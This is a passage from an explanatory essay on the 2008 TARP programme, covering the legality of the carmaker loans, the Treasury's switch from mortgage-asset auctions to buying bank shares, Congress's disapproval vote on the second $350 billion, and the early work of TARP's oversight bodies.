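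In Chrysler's case the lawyers argued more narrowly that the secretary could treat the company as connected to Chrysler Financial, which lent to car buyers and dealers and could not survive without Chrysler. This at least gives the word "financial" a meaning. But many lenders depend on a company that is not a lender. A small-town bank may depend on the local factory, and nobody would call the factory a financial institution. The argument would have been stronger if the money had gone to Chrysler Financial.

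Critics also argued that if EESA already covered carmakers, Congress would have had no reason to debate the failed December bill to rescue them. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt or attach conditions. Later votes do not settle the question either. In January 2009 the House passed a bill to tighten TARP's conditions that would also have expressly authorised aid to carmakers, which suggests that members thought the authority was missing or at least uncertain, but the bill never became law. In July the Senate rejected an amendment to restrict TARP money for GM and Chrysler, so most senators were apparently willing to let the aid stand.

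A legal challenge by three Indiana public funds, including the state police pension trust, could have settled the matter. The funds held part of Chrysler's secured debt (loans backed by the company's property). When Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, it planned to sell its business to a new company with the help of TARP money. The Indiana funds argued that the sale was unlawful, partly because the Treasury had no authority to spend the money on a carmaker.

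The bankruptcy judge held that the Indiana funds had no standing, the right to bring a particular complaint to court. The agent for all the secured lenders had accepted the sale, which bound the funds too. The judge also found that the lenders would receive at least as much as their collateral was worth, so the funds had suffered no injury. The appeal court agreed. In June the Supreme Court refused to stop the sale, which then went through. In September the funds asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but their petition left out the question of TARP authority. In December 2009 the justices set aside the appeal court's judgment and ordered that court to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

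In GM's bankruptcy, the judge found that the party questioning the Treasury's lending lacked standing and that the question was moot. But in his order approving the sale, issued the same day, he called the lending "a valid use of funds pursuant to EESA". The Panel described the court's views as ambiguous at best.

The Panel called the legal question "a close one". It thought that judges might defer to the Treasury under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. But it doubted that the Treasury qualified for this deference. Officials had explained their position in court filings, oral argument and testimony without setting out a single formal interpretation, and Paulson simply assumed in his December letter that carmakers counted as financial institutions. The Panel asked the Treasury to publish its legal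 analysis.

Even this cautious report passed by only two votes to one, with Representative Jeb Hensarling, a Republican, voting against it. In a separate dissent that December, Hensarling (2009) called the carmaker rescues abuses of the programme and urged the Treasury to let the programme expire at the end of the year.

The government would have a harder time today arguing that a carmaker is a "financial institution" under EESA. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. The best reading probably excludes carmakers, since a reading that included them would cover almost every company. But the limit was hard to enforce in court, because taxpayers generally can't sue over how the government spends money, and the companies that received it had no reason to.

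### Could Congress hand over so much power?

If the secretary could lend to almost any company whose failure threatened the markets, as the government argued, then the law authorized the loans, but that reading raises a constitutional problem. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress cannot pass that power to the executive. Congress can let officials fill in the details of a law, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has required it to give them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

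The Panel reported the criticism that the carmaker loans broke this doctrine, but the evidence it attributed to the critics was the failed December bill. The bill's failure bears on a different complaint, that the Treasury went beyond what Congress had allowed. If it did, the loans were unlawful, but the act itself may be constitutional. The delegation complaint is strongest if the Treasury stayed within the act, because then Congress had set hardly any limits.

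Gary Lawson, a legal scholar, attacked the act on constitutional grounds in *Burying the Constitution Under a TARP* (2010). In his general view of delegation, Congress must itself decide the questions that matter most to a law and may leave only lesser ones to officials. EESA does badly by this standard because Congress decided how much the Treasury could spend and for how long, but left the secretary to decide what to buy, at what price, and whether to rescue banks, an insurer or a car company.

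Courts have been much more lenient than Lawson. The Supreme Court struck down laws for lack of an intelligible principle only in 1935, and it has upheld laws that told regulators little more than to act in the public interest. It applied the same test in 2025, when it upheld the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. A judge would probably have accepted "necessary to promote financial market stability" as enough guidance, especially with a spending limit and an expiry date.

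Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, defend broad delegation on more practical grounds. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), they compare the autumn of 2008 with the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both times the executive asked for sweeping powers, and Congress objected, added some conditions and granted most of what the executive wanted. They expect this pattern in any serious emergency because legislators lack the information and time to write detailed rules and don't want to be blamed if a refusal ends in disaster. In their view, politics restrains the executive in a crisis far more than law does.

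The passage of EESA fits this description well, since the Treasury got a power to buy as broad as it had wanted. But Posner and Vermeule explain why Congress delegates, which doesn't answer Lawson, who could accept their explanation and still think the result unconstitutional.

Their account also fits December less well than September. Legislators had time to consider the carmakers. They held hearings, drafted a bill for two named companies and chose where the money would come from. After a minority of senators blocked the bill, the president used a power Congress had granted in October for a different emergency. Even if panic justifies passing a vague law, it does not obviously justify using that law two months later to get around a failed vote.

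Congress cut the programme back in 2010 but did not change the definitions. Their original wording is still in the U.S. Code, under *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

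## Why the Treasury bought bank shares instead of mortgage assets

The law allowed Paulson to buy either mortgage assets or bank shares, and in October 2008 his staff prepared to buy both. They paid for the first bank shares on 28 October. They could not have held an auction for mortgage securities before December. At the first auction they would have bought a few hundred million dollars' worth, compared with $25 billion for the shares of one large bank.

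### The reverse auctions

The Treasury planned to buy mortgage securities through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to supply a single buyer and the lowest price wins. The securities hardly traded because buyers and sellers disagreed widely about their prices. Officials hoped the auctions would remove some of them from the banks' books and show what the rest were worth. In early September the fund looked large enough. Swagel recalls that American firms held about $1 trillion of whole loans and another $1 trillion of securities built from loans, so $700 billion would have bought about a third of the total.

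But Jester and colleagues count more than 20,000 different securities, each backed by its own pool of loans, and the loans varied in age and in the borrowers' credit records. Often only a few firms owned a given security, so an auction for that security alone would have had too few sellers to push the price down.

If the Treasury bought different securities in one auction, owners would offer their worst ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose one security will repay 60 cents on the dollar and another 40, and the owners know this better than the Treasury does. The owner of the worse security can profit by selling at 45 cents, but the owner of the better one will not sell at that price. The Treasury would take the lowest offer and pay 45 cents for something worth 40. Academic auction specialists helped the Treasury design rules for comparing different securities, but Swagel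 says the rules could only reduce the problem.

Congress had made offers harder to compare by requiring warrants. Its staff insisted on warrants in the firm that sold the security, so every seller would be offering a security and a small stake in itself as one package. Swagel gives the example of a security worth $10 and warrants worth $2, for which the Treasury would pay $12. If a second bank offered an identical security with warrants worth $1 and asked for $11, its offer would look cheaper, though the two would be equally good. To compare them, the Treasury would have had to value each bank's warrants. Their value depended on how likely the bank was to recover, which nobody knew in October 2008.

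Congress also banned "unjust enrichment", which it defined as the Treasury paying more for a security than the seller had paid. Legislators did not want speculators to buy cheaply from desperate banks and sell to the taxpayer at a profit. Swagel thinks the rule was counterproductive because it removed hedge funds' reason to buy securities from banks in late September and sell them to the Treasury later. Those purchases would have taken the securities off the banks' books weeks before the Treasury could. He is right about the incentive, though members of Congress would probably have struggled to defend the hedge funds' profits to voters.

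The plan to buy mortgage assets also faced more ordinary obstacles. The limits on executives' pay applied once a firm's asset sales passed certain amounts, so the Treasury needed a system to add up sales across all of a firm's subsidiaries. The contractor that was supposed to run the auctions did not seem to understand why their design mattered, although Swagel concedes that the Treasury was sending it mixed signals.

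Some officials also feared that even successful auctions would produce very low prices. Other firms might then have to revalue similar securities and find themselves insolvent. Swagel answered that the Treasury could raise the price by buying a larger share of each security. It probably could have, but if it had adjusted its purchases until the price looked safe, the auctions would no longer have measured what the securities were worth.

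Treasury staff also thought that they needed to spend at least $200 billion to make a difference, but they expected the auctions to grow to only $5 billion or $10 billion a month. The authority to buy could last until October 2010 at the latest, 22 months after a first auction in December 2008. At $5 billion a month, the Treasury would have spent $110 billion by then. To reach $200 billion, it would have had to spend about $9 billion a month.

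Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, asks in a comment published with Swagel's paper why the auctions were not ready sooner. The Treasury had been considering asset purchases since March, and he compares the result to a hurricane plan that starts working two months after the hurricane. The comparison is a little unfair, since Congress did not add the warrants and the rule on unjust enrichment until late September. But officials knew in March that the securities differed from one another, and they did not need a vote to start working out how to price them.

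### What $10 billion buys

Even a perfect auction would have added little capital to the banks per dollar spent. Suppose the Treasury spends $10 billion on a bank that values its securities at the current market price, and that regulators require a dollar of capital for every ten dollars of assets. The table shows the rounded changes in billions of dollars.

| What the Treasury buys | Cash | Securities | Capital | Extra assets the new capital supports |
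|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities at the going price | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Securities at 5% above the price before the programme | +10 | −9.5 | +0.5 | 5 |
| New shares in the bank | +10 | 0 | +10 | 100 |

In the first case, the bank can lend out its new cash, but those loans only replace the securities it sold. In the third case, it can support $100 billion of lending, although it would have to borrow $90 billion of that. Jester and colleagues estimated that each dollar invested in a bank could support $8 to $12 of lending.

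The middle row shows Swagel's reply to economists who said asset purchases could help banks only if the Treasury deliberately overpaid. He argued that the announcement alone would raise prices, so the Treasury could pay a fair price that was still higher than the old one, and the bank would gain capital without a subsidy. This answers the charge of overpaying well, but the bank gains only about a twentieth of the capital it would gain if the Treasury spent the same money on its shares.

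The table leaves out the best argument for asset purchases, which is that they could raise the price of securities the Treasury didn't buy. Paulson expected prices to rise across the market and banks to revalue the securities they still held. If $1 trillion of securities rose by 5 percent, their owners would gain $50 billion of capital, even if the Treasury had bought only a small fraction. Nobody knew whether this would happen. The auctions were also supposed to protect taxpayers by finding the lowest price at which banks would sell, which conflicted with the aim of persuading investors that the securities were worth more.

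The table also makes asset purchases look more effective than they would have been, because many banks still valued their securities above the market price. If a bank records securities at $11 billion and sells them for $10 billion, its reported capital falls by $1 billion, even if $10 billion is more than anyone else would pay. Jester and colleagues therefore thought that purchases would add much capital directly only if the Treasury paid well above the value on the bank's books, which most people would have considered overpaying.

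### From the vote to the first payment

Paulson changed his mind before Congress had finished voting. After the House rejected the bill on 29 September, Bernanke and some of Paulson's advisers, Jester and colleagues, told him that the government would most likely have to put capital into the banks. He agreed and told President Bush that this would probably be necessary. Jester and colleagues report that on 3 October he asked his staff how soon they could start buying bad assets. He also told them, "Figure out a way we can put equity into these companies."

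Banks grew more distrustful of one another in the week after the law passed, which strengthened the case for acting quickly. Analysts measure this distrust by the gap between the interest rate on a one-month loan between banks and the expected rate on overnight loans over the same month. A wide gap means that banks want a lot of extra interest for the risk that the borrower fails within the month. Swagel puts the gap at about 2.5 percentage points when the law passed and nearly 3.5 in the first full week of October.

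On 8 October the British government announced that it would put capital into its large banks and guarantee their new borrowing. The same day, Paulson said publicly that the new law allowed the Treasury to inject capital into financial institutions. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam, 2021) identifies this as the first time he had said so in those terms. Six days later the Treasury adopted a combination similar to Britain's, though Paulson had asked his staff to work on share purchases before the British announcement.

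Treasury staff were already planning a matching scheme, in which the government would invest alongside private investors on similar terms. By October even strong banks could not find private investors on acceptable terms, so the staff dropped the matching requirement. Between Thursday 9 October and Monday 13 October, they wrote the terms for the Treasury to buy shares alone.

That Monday the chief executives of nine banks came to the Treasury. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had chosen the banks and the amounts. Officials wanted strong banks to take the money along with weak ones, because if only weak banks took it, lenders would treat acceptance as a sign of trouble. The officials set aside nine offices so that each chief executive could call his board in private and answer the same day, and all nine agreed.

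Swagel insists that the Treasury had no legal power to make a bank accept capital, so it had to offer a deal that banks would be unwise to refuse. In the discussion of Swagel's paper, the economist Alan Blinder replied that Paulson did force some banks to take the money, and that those banks had made clear to the press that they did not want it. Both can be right, because the banks could legally have refused, but their regulators were in the room and few bankers would want to be the only one to say no.

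The Treasury announced the Capital Purchase Program on 14 October. The same day, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said it would guarantee new bank debt, which would help the banks borrow. Paulson said of the plan, "We regret having to take these actions," according to PBS's *U.S. Treasury to Inject $250 Billion into Banks* (2008).

The U.S. Treasury's *Troubled Asset Relief Program Transactions Report* (2009) dates the first purchases to 28 October 2008. That was 14 days after the announcement, 25 days after the law passed and 38 days after the Treasury sent Congress its draft on 20 September. By then, Paulson had decided not to hold the auctions.

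### The second reversal

The auction team returned from New York on Sunday 26 October believing it could make the asset purchases work. That evening Paulson and his senior staff decided to cancel them. Noam Scheiber, writing in The New Republic, points out that this was a second change of course, and possibly the more important one. After 14 October the Treasury could still have bought both assets and shares, and Paulson had expected it to do so.

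The Treasury bought bank shares instead of mortgage assets mainly because it didn't have enough money for both. Congress had released only half of the $700 billion, and the Treasury had set aside $250 billion of that half for bank shares. That left $100 billion, some of which AIG needed, while auctions to buy mortgage assets needed at least $200 billion. The New York Fed estimated that banks might need $100 billion more capital in a moderate recession, and perhaps another $250 billion or more in a severe one. Swagel adds that by early November officials also expected to need money for the carmakers.

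Paulson announced the decision on 12 November in *Remarks by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Financial Rescue Package*. He said that buying mortgage assets was "not the most effective way" to use the fund, but that the Treasury would keep studying smaller, targeted purchases. Six days later, in *Testimony by Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. Before the House Committee*, Paulson (2008) argued that $700 billion of asset purchases would have had a significant effect in mid-September, but that half that sum in a worse economy "simply isn't enough firepower."

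Scheiber thinks the country was lucky that Treasury Secretary Paulson would accept so much embarrassment to change a plan. He has a good case on the economics, because an auction programme that needed two years or more to spend its money was little use in a panic, and cancelling it left money for the next administration. But the change did more political damage than he allows, because Paulson was also giving up part of what Congress had bargained for.

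### The terms of the shares

U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Government Actions to Strengthen Market Stability* (2008) set out the main terms, and Lawson and Kulam give the rest. These are the terms for banks with publicly traded shares:

| Term | What the bank accepted |
|---|---|
| Amount | Between 1% and 3% of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion |
| Dividend to the Treasury | 5% a year for five years, then 9% |
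| Votes | None on ordinary matters, but the Treasury could appoint two directors after six missed quarterly dividends |
| Warrants | The right to buy ordinary shares worth 15% of the investment |
| Dividends to other shareholders | Allowed, but no increase for three years without the Treasury's approval |
| Top executives' pay | No large severance payments; repayment of bonuses based on false figures |

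Regulators calculate a bank's risk-weighted assets by counting safe assets, such as government bonds, at less than their full value. The Treasury would buy shares worth no more than 3 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so its purchase could raise a bank's capital from 8 percent of those assets to 11 percent at most.

The warrants ran for ten years and let the Treasury buy ordinary shares at their average price over the previous 20 trading days. If the Treasury invested $10 billion, it could buy $1.5 billion of shares at that price. If the share price later rose to twice that level, the shares would be worth $3 billion and the Treasury would gain $1.5 billion.

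These terms were deliberately generous to the banks, because the Treasury wanted thousands of them to apply quickly and a healthy bank would have ignored a harsh offer. Swagel accepts that the Treasury overpaid compared with the investor Warren Buffett, who had got better terms from Goldman Sachs in September. Critics particularly objected that banks could take public money while still paying dividends to their other shareholders. Frederic Mishkin, another economist in the discussion of Swagel's paper, worried about the lack of conditions. He noted that the managers of a heavily indebted company have an incentive to pass new capital on to shareholders, and perhaps to themselves.

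Regulators judge a bank mainly by its Tier 1 capital, the kind they trust most to absorb losses, and the Treasury's preferred shares did not initially qualify. Preferred shares counted as Tier 1 only if the bank never had to make up missed dividends, and the Treasury would not give up its claim to them. The Federal Reserve (2008) therefore changed the rule on 16 October to count the Treasury's shares in full. Many investors remained sceptical because preferred shares absorb losses less readily than ordinary ones. Jester and colleagues reply that the government could agree to convert its shares into ordinary ones if a bank needed it, as later happened at Citigroup.

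The nine banks' shares of the first $125 billion were:

| Bank | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo | 25 each |
| Bank of America | 15 |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch | 10 each |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 3 |
| State Street | 2 |

Eight of the banks received $115 billion in October. Merrill Lynch was merging with Bank of America, which received the remaining $10 billion after the merger closed in January. The Treasury then worked through applications from smaller banks. By 31 January 2009 it had invested $195.3 billion in 359 institutions (U.S. Treasury, 2009), and 707 eventually took part.

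The U.S. Treasury's list of transactions gives the pricing mechanism for the large banks as "Par", meaning that the Treasury paid the full face value of the shares, whichever bank was selling. It could move so fast because it did not try to find a fair price for each bank's shares, although it had spent weeks trying to find one for each mortgage security. A promise of 5 percent a year from a shaky bank is worth less than the same promise from a sound one, so the weakest banks received the largest subsidy. The economist Caroline Hoxby said that people had argued over whether a mortgage asset was worth 76 or 81 cents on the dollar, but nobody made such calculations for the other ways the government spent its money.

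### The charge of bait and switch

In September, Paulson led people to expect that the Treasury would buy mortgage assets. "It is an asset purchase program," he told a House committee on 24 September, in testimony that Lawson and Kulam quote. Supporters and opponents in Congress understood it the same way. Representative Lewis of California supported the bill as a plan to relieve the credit system by buying bad mortgage debts and other "toxic assets". Brad Sherman, who opposed it, complained on 3 October that the money would buy toxic assets then sitting in safes in London, Riyadh and Beijing, according to the Congressional Record (2008). When the Treasury announced the share purchases, the trade publication Central Banking called them an "about-turn".

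Swagel denies that this was a bait and switch, and there is good evidence that Paulson meant what he said in September. Paulson disliked government ownership of banks and had preferred asset purchases since the spring. His staff kept preparing the auctions until 26 October. After the finance ministers met on 10 October, *Statement by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. Following Meeting of the G-7* still described plans to buy both mortgage assets and shares.

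What Paulson left unsaid in the last days before the vote is harder to defend. In his November remarks he said it was clear to him by 3 October that asset purchases would take too long and would not be sufficient. By then he had told the president that a capital programme would probably be necessary. He did not tell the public plainly about this option until 8 October. The possibility was not secret, because Barney Frank had said on the record on the day of the vote that the law allowed capital injections. But a member who relied on Paulson's testimony was voting on a plan that Paulson no longer thought was enough.

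Paulson had a reason to keep quiet about buying bank shares. The House had just rejected the bill, share prices had collapsed, and a second defeat might have been worse. Swagel claims that an open proposal to buy shares would have won no votes from House Republicans, which explains why Paulson might have feared making one. That claim also creates a legitimacy problem for the purchases, however sincere Paulson was.

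The bill passed with 172 Democratic votes and 91 Republican ones, so it would have failed without the Republicans. By Swagel's account, all 91 would have voted against buying bank shares, the plan that the Treasury announced eleven days later. If Paulson was sincere, as Swagel also says, that bears on whether he deceived them but doesn't show that they agreed to what he did with the money.

Bank shares were on the Treasury's own list of options in March, and economists had been recommending from the start that the government put capital into banks. This weakens the argument that legislators who vote for a wide power accept that officials may use it in unwelcome ways, which is fair when officials meet a problem nobody had thought of.

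Swagel's claim may be wrong, since the proposal was never made and its support was never counted. He was also imagining a proposal that opponents would have portrayed as nationalising the banks. A plan to buy non-voting shares in healthy banks might have won more support, especially after the stock market fell 18 percent in the week following the vote. But this does not help the Treasury much, because if some House Republicans would have accepted share purchases, the problem of consent is smaller but Paulson also had less excuse for not asking them.

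Economists, notably faculty at the University of Chicago's business school, were among the plan's loudest critics in September. Their alternatives also reached Congress. The index in GovInfo's *Secretary of the Treasury* shows that members placed at least two articles arguing for putting capital into banks directly in the record of 3 October. Zingales proposed changing bankruptcy law to force the banks' lenders to swap some of what the banks owed them for shares, which would have raised the banks' capital at the lenders' expense instead of the taxpayers'. Swagel answers that Congress had spent years on its last big bankruptcy law and could not have rewritten it in a week, but he credits the academics with helping to build support for the eventual switch to buying bank shares.

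Zingales and Swagel disagree most deeply about the role of Congress. Swagel treats its likely refusal as an obstacle that the Treasury had to work around. Zingales answers that a lack of political consensus "in a democracy should be a constraint", and calls the House's first vote against the bill a high point of American democracy. In the same discussion, the economist Justin Wolfers called it a big mistake to take public positions on policy without knowing how politics works. Zingales conceded that economists should not blame officials for failing to do what they had no power to do. By that standard, Paulson can't be blamed for what he chose to ask for in September, but he can still be criticized for October, when he had the power and used it to buy bank shares, which by Swagel's account the House would have refused to allow.

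The decision to buy bank shares also gave homeowners a grievance. Much of the debate on 3 October concerned foreclosures, and Frank planned to spend most of his time on members' questions about the bill, many of them about its foreclosure provisions. But the law's main instruction to help homeowners applied only "to the extent that" the Treasury acquired mortgages and related assets. If the Treasury had owned mortgages, it could have lowered the payments or pressed the companies that collected them to do so. Buying bank shares didn't trigger the instruction and gave the Treasury much less leverage. Paulson acknowledged on 12 November that "we must find another way to meet that commitment." Blinder observed that the act mentioned avoiding foreclosures 12 to 15 times, yet the Bush administration spent none of the fund on it.

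By early November, Treasury officials doubted that Congress would release the other half of the money. Swagel recalls that they concluded the Treasury could not again request a fund for one purpose and spend it on another. Less than two months later, however, the Treasury used the fund to lend to General Motors.

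## Instalments, reports and watchdogs

The instalments were the strongest control in EESA because they could keep money in the Treasury, but a president could overcome them with the support of just over a third of one chamber of Congress. The watchdogs could inspect, ask questions and publish what they learned. The Treasury had paid out more than $190 billion by the time the first watchdog reported, on 2 December 2008.

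### The power to say no

Under section 115, the Treasury secretary could hold up to $250 billion of troubled assets from the day the act became law. The limit rose to $350 billion once the president certified in writing that the secretary needed more. For the other $350 billion, the president had to send Congress a report on the secretary's plan and wait 15 days. The secretary could then use the money unless Congress had enacted a joint resolution of disapproval.

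A president ordinarily needs Congress to approve spending, but Section 115 gave him the full $350 billion unless Congress enacted a joint resolution to block it. Opponents needed more than a majority, because the president could veto the resolution and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. If every member voted, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives could uphold the veto and release the money.

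The second half would have been much harder to get if Congress had had to approve it. The president would have needed a majority in the House and, under the usual Senate rules, 60 senators to end debate. Senator Sam Brownback said he had argued for such a vote in October, but "all we could get was this disapproval process", according to the Congressional Record's *Disapproval of Obligations Under the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2009). Congress could not have prevented the president from vetoing its disapproval, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without sending its resolution to the president.

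Opponents got a guaranteed vote. House committees could not keep the resolution from reaching the floor, and senators could debate it for at most ten hours. But nobody could amend it, so a senator who was willing to release the money only if banks lent more of it could not add that condition.

The split had an effect even before any vote, since it was a large part of why Paulson gave up the mortgage auctions.

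### The vote of January 2009

On 12 January 2009, eight days before Barack Obama took office, President Bush requested the second half of the money on Obama's behalf. In his report, which was supposed to set out the secretary's plan, Bush told Congress that the outgoing administration did not intend to allocate any of the money, and referred members to a letter from Lawrence Summers, Obama's choice to direct the National Economic Council (beSpacific's *Troubled Assets Relief Program Section 115 Plan to Exercise Authority* (2009)). Twenty-six mostly conservative groups complained that a request without restraints did not meet the act's requirement for a detailed plan. Their complaint was reasonable, since Congress was judging the intentions of people who did not yet hold office.

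Barney Frank and Christopher Dodd, who chaired the two main committees, had indicated that a written pledge of reform would satisfy them, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *Bush Requests Release of Remaining TARP, Congress Calls for Conditions*. Summers sent a fuller pledge on 15 January, the day of the Senate vote. In *Letter from Lawrence H. Summers to Congressional Leaders* (2009), he promised $50 billion to $100 billion to reduce foreclosures, publication of the terms of every investment, quarterly figures on lending and limits on executives' pay. He also wrote that the new administration had "no intention of using any funds to implement an industrial policy".

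The Senate rejected the disapproval resolution 52 to 42. Eight Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders voted to block the money, and one of the Democrats, Ben Nelson, blamed the Bush administration's mismanagement of the first half (Roll Call's *Senate Approves Remaining $350 Billion in Bailout Funding* (2009)). Six Republicans voted to release it, and if they had switched sides, the resolution would have passed the Senate 48 to 46.

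Some senators had changed their minds since October. Tom Coburn had voted for the fund but now voted to block the rest of the money, because the Treasury had handled it in a way "completely opposite of the way we were told". Jim Webb was just as unhappy with the switch to bank shares but voted to release the money. He said "we cannot amend this document", so he had asked Obama for personal guarantees on pay, taxpayers' share of any gains, and having at least three officials decide where the money went. He added that he would probably have refused a new request from Bush.

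The Senate's decision was decisive because a resolution needed to pass both chambers. The House still voted on 22 January, disapproving of the release by 270 to 155. According to the Congressional Record, Frank called the vote "a big public opinion poll" and blamed it on a drafting error. He thought the rules should have cancelled the second chamber's vote once the first had rejected the resolution.

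With these numbers, it mattered that Congress had to vote to block the money rather than to approve it. If the act had required approval, 52 senators would not have been enough to end a filibuster, and the House would have refused. With a disapproval vote, even the 270 representatives fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. However, the House members knew their votes would change nothing, which made it easier to oppose an unpopular programme. Some might have voted differently if a refusal had stopped the money.

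Summers's promises had no legal force. Senator Lamar Alexander, one of the six Republicans, said he would have voted the other way without Obama's assurance that the money was not for "new industry-by-industry bailouts". The letter allowed more aid to carmakers if they restructured, and the car programme eventually grew from $19.5 billion in late January to $79.7 billion. The Treasury did worse on the promise to homeowners, paying out only $13.06 billion for housing by August 2014, about a quarter of the smallest sum Summers had named.

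### Who was watching, and when

The U.S. Congress required the Treasury to post the price of each purchase online within two business days. The Treasury also had to send Congress a general report within 60 days of first using its authority and every 30 days after that. Within a week of each $50 billion in commitments, it had to explain the prices it had paid and what effect it thought the purchases had had. These disclosures all covered deals the Treasury had already made. On 28 October alone it bought $115 billion of bank shares, so Congress could not have used a report on the first $50 billion to influence the second.

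Four bodies oversaw the programme. On paper the Financial Stability Oversight Board was the most powerful, because it had authority "to ensure" that the secretary's policies fitted the purposes of the act and protected taxpayers. But Congress did not say how the board should do this, and it made the secretary one of the five members. The others were the heads of the Fed, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the housing department and the agency that regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The secretary could not be chairman, so Bernanke, who had asked Congress for the fund alongside Paulson, chaired the board. Its minutes for 10 December list Paulson among the members taking part and show that Kashkari, who ran the programme, was also present (Financial Stability Oversight Board, 2008). The board could help agencies to coordinate, but it was not independent of the people it supervised.

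The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an independent agency that audits the government for Congress, could not veto a purchase. But the programme's managers had to fix any deficiency it found or certify to Congress that no action was necessary.

The Special Inspector General for TARP (SIGTARP) could audit the programme and investigate crime. Congress told the president to nominate one "as soon as practicable" after the programme had begun, so the office was bound to start late. The Senate confirmed Neil Barofsky as the first Special Inspector General on 8 December 2008, and he took office a week later, according to SIGTARP's *Initial Report to the Congress* (2009).

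The law professor Elizabeth Warren chaired the five-member Congressional Oversight Panel. The panel could hold hearings and publish reports, but it could not subpoena documents.

The table shows their dates and how much money had already been paid out by then. The totals up to 16 January are rounded sums of the purchases and loans listed in the timeline of GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009), including those made on the day itself.

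| Date | Step | Paid out by then |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2008 | Treasury buys its first bank shares | $115 billion |
| 2 December | GAO publishes its first report | $192 billion |
| 5 December | Treasury delivers its first regular report to Congress | $195 billion |
| 10 December | Congressional Oversight Panel publishes its first report | $195 billion |
| 15 December | Special Inspector General takes office | $198 billion |
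| 15 January 2009 | Senate votes on the second half | $265 billion |
| 16 January | Oversight board publishes its first quarterly report | $288 billion |
| 6 February | Panel publishes its valuation of the purchases | At least $294 billion |
| Week of 9 February | Special Inspector General delivers his first report | Nearly $300 billion |

The table slightly understates the early oversight by GAO, whose auditors were already at work in October and November while the money was being paid out. But more than half of the first $350 billion was gone before anyone outside the government's own agencies published an assessment of the programme. Barofsky told senators that nearly $300 billion had "already been expended" when he first reported (*Testimony Before the Senate Committee on The Judiciary*, 2009).

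### What the auditors found

For their first report, GAO's auditors read the Treasury's contracts and guidance and met officials, contractors and the eight banks that had received money in October. They found that the Treasury's standard agreement did not require a bank to track or report how it used the money. The Treasury had also not decided how to check whether banks were obeying the limits on dividends and pay. The office running TARP had about 48 people in late November, only five of them permanent hires. Dodaro, GAO's acting head, presented GAO's nine recommendations to a House committee in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008). They included tracking whether banks' activities fitted the programme's aims, enforcing the conditions, hiring faster and managing contractors' conflicts of interest.

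The Treasury resisted the recommendation on tracking and preferred to develop general measures of the programme's success. It argued, reasonably, that because cash is interchangeable, a list of loans would not show what the public money had achieved. A bank that received $10 billion and then lent $10 billion might have made the same loans anyway. GAO accepted that money is interchangeable but thought figures from each bank would still help show whether lending was recovering. Without them, the public had to rely on answers like JPMorgan Chase's to the Associated Press, "We have lent some of it, we have not lent some of it," which Senator David Vitter read out in the January debate.

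By 30 January 2009 the Treasury had taken steps on all nine of GAO's recommendations but had fully carried out only one. It had agreed to survey the 20 largest recipients every month about their lending. GAO wanted something similar for all 317 banks that had received money by then.

The panel struggled to get answers from the Treasury. It asked ten questions in its first report. In January it listed four subjects on which it still needed more information, including how banks were using the money and what the Treasury's strategy was. It wrote again on 28 January and asked for a reply by 18 February.

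The panel did better when it hired experts instead of asking the Treasury. Paulson had assured it in December that the preferred shares were worth "at or near par", meaning about what the Treasury had paid for them. To test this, three advisers, two of them finance professors, designed a study of the ten largest investments, and the valuation firm Duff & Phelps carried it out. Because none of the Treasury's shares or warrants traded on a market, the firm used several methods and only public information to estimate what investors would have paid for similar ones just after each deal was announced.

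According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009), the Treasury received about $66 of value for every $100 it spent in the ten deals. It got $78 per $100 from the eight deals with supposedly healthy banks, but only $41 from its purchases of AIG shares and its second purchase from Citigroup. Assuming that 311 smaller deals had gone as well as the eight, the panel estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion in 2008 and early 2009 for assets worth about $176 billion, a shortfall of $78 billion.

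The estimates also show how much the subsidy varied when the Treasury offered every bank the same terms. Of the money it invested in U.S. Bancorp, 5 percent was a subsidy, compared with 38 percent at Citigroup and 42 percent at Morgan Stanley. The panel's lawyers thought that standard contracts had probably helped the Treasury act quickly and reach many banks. This speed cost less than the full $78 billion, though, because $35 billion of that came from the rescue of AIG and the second Citigroup deal.

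The panel's $78 billion figure measured the subsidy at the time of each deal, when investors were demanding very high returns to hold any bank's shares. It was not a forecast of taxpayers' eventual losses, and the Treasury later recovered more from the bank programme than it had put in. The panel did not decide whether the subsidy was justified. A bank gains nothing from selling shares to the government at exactly the price investors would pay, so a voluntary programme for thousands of banks needed some subsidy. But Paulson had told the public that it was getting full value, and the panel showed that this was wrong. Its finding came 101 days after the first purchase, too late to change the price of any share in the study.

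Unlike the other watchdogs, the inspector general could stop a payment through a criminal investigation. The Treasury had provisionally approved $553 million for Colonial Bank in Alabama, on condition that the bank raise private capital. Investigators found that the chairman of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a large mortgage lender, had worked with associates to convince the bank's parent company, falsely, that they had found enough investors. The bank never got the public money, and in 2011 a jury convicted the chairman of fraud. Such a watchdog is useful against people who lie to get public money, but is of little use against an official who overpays openly and legally.

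### New conditions for old money

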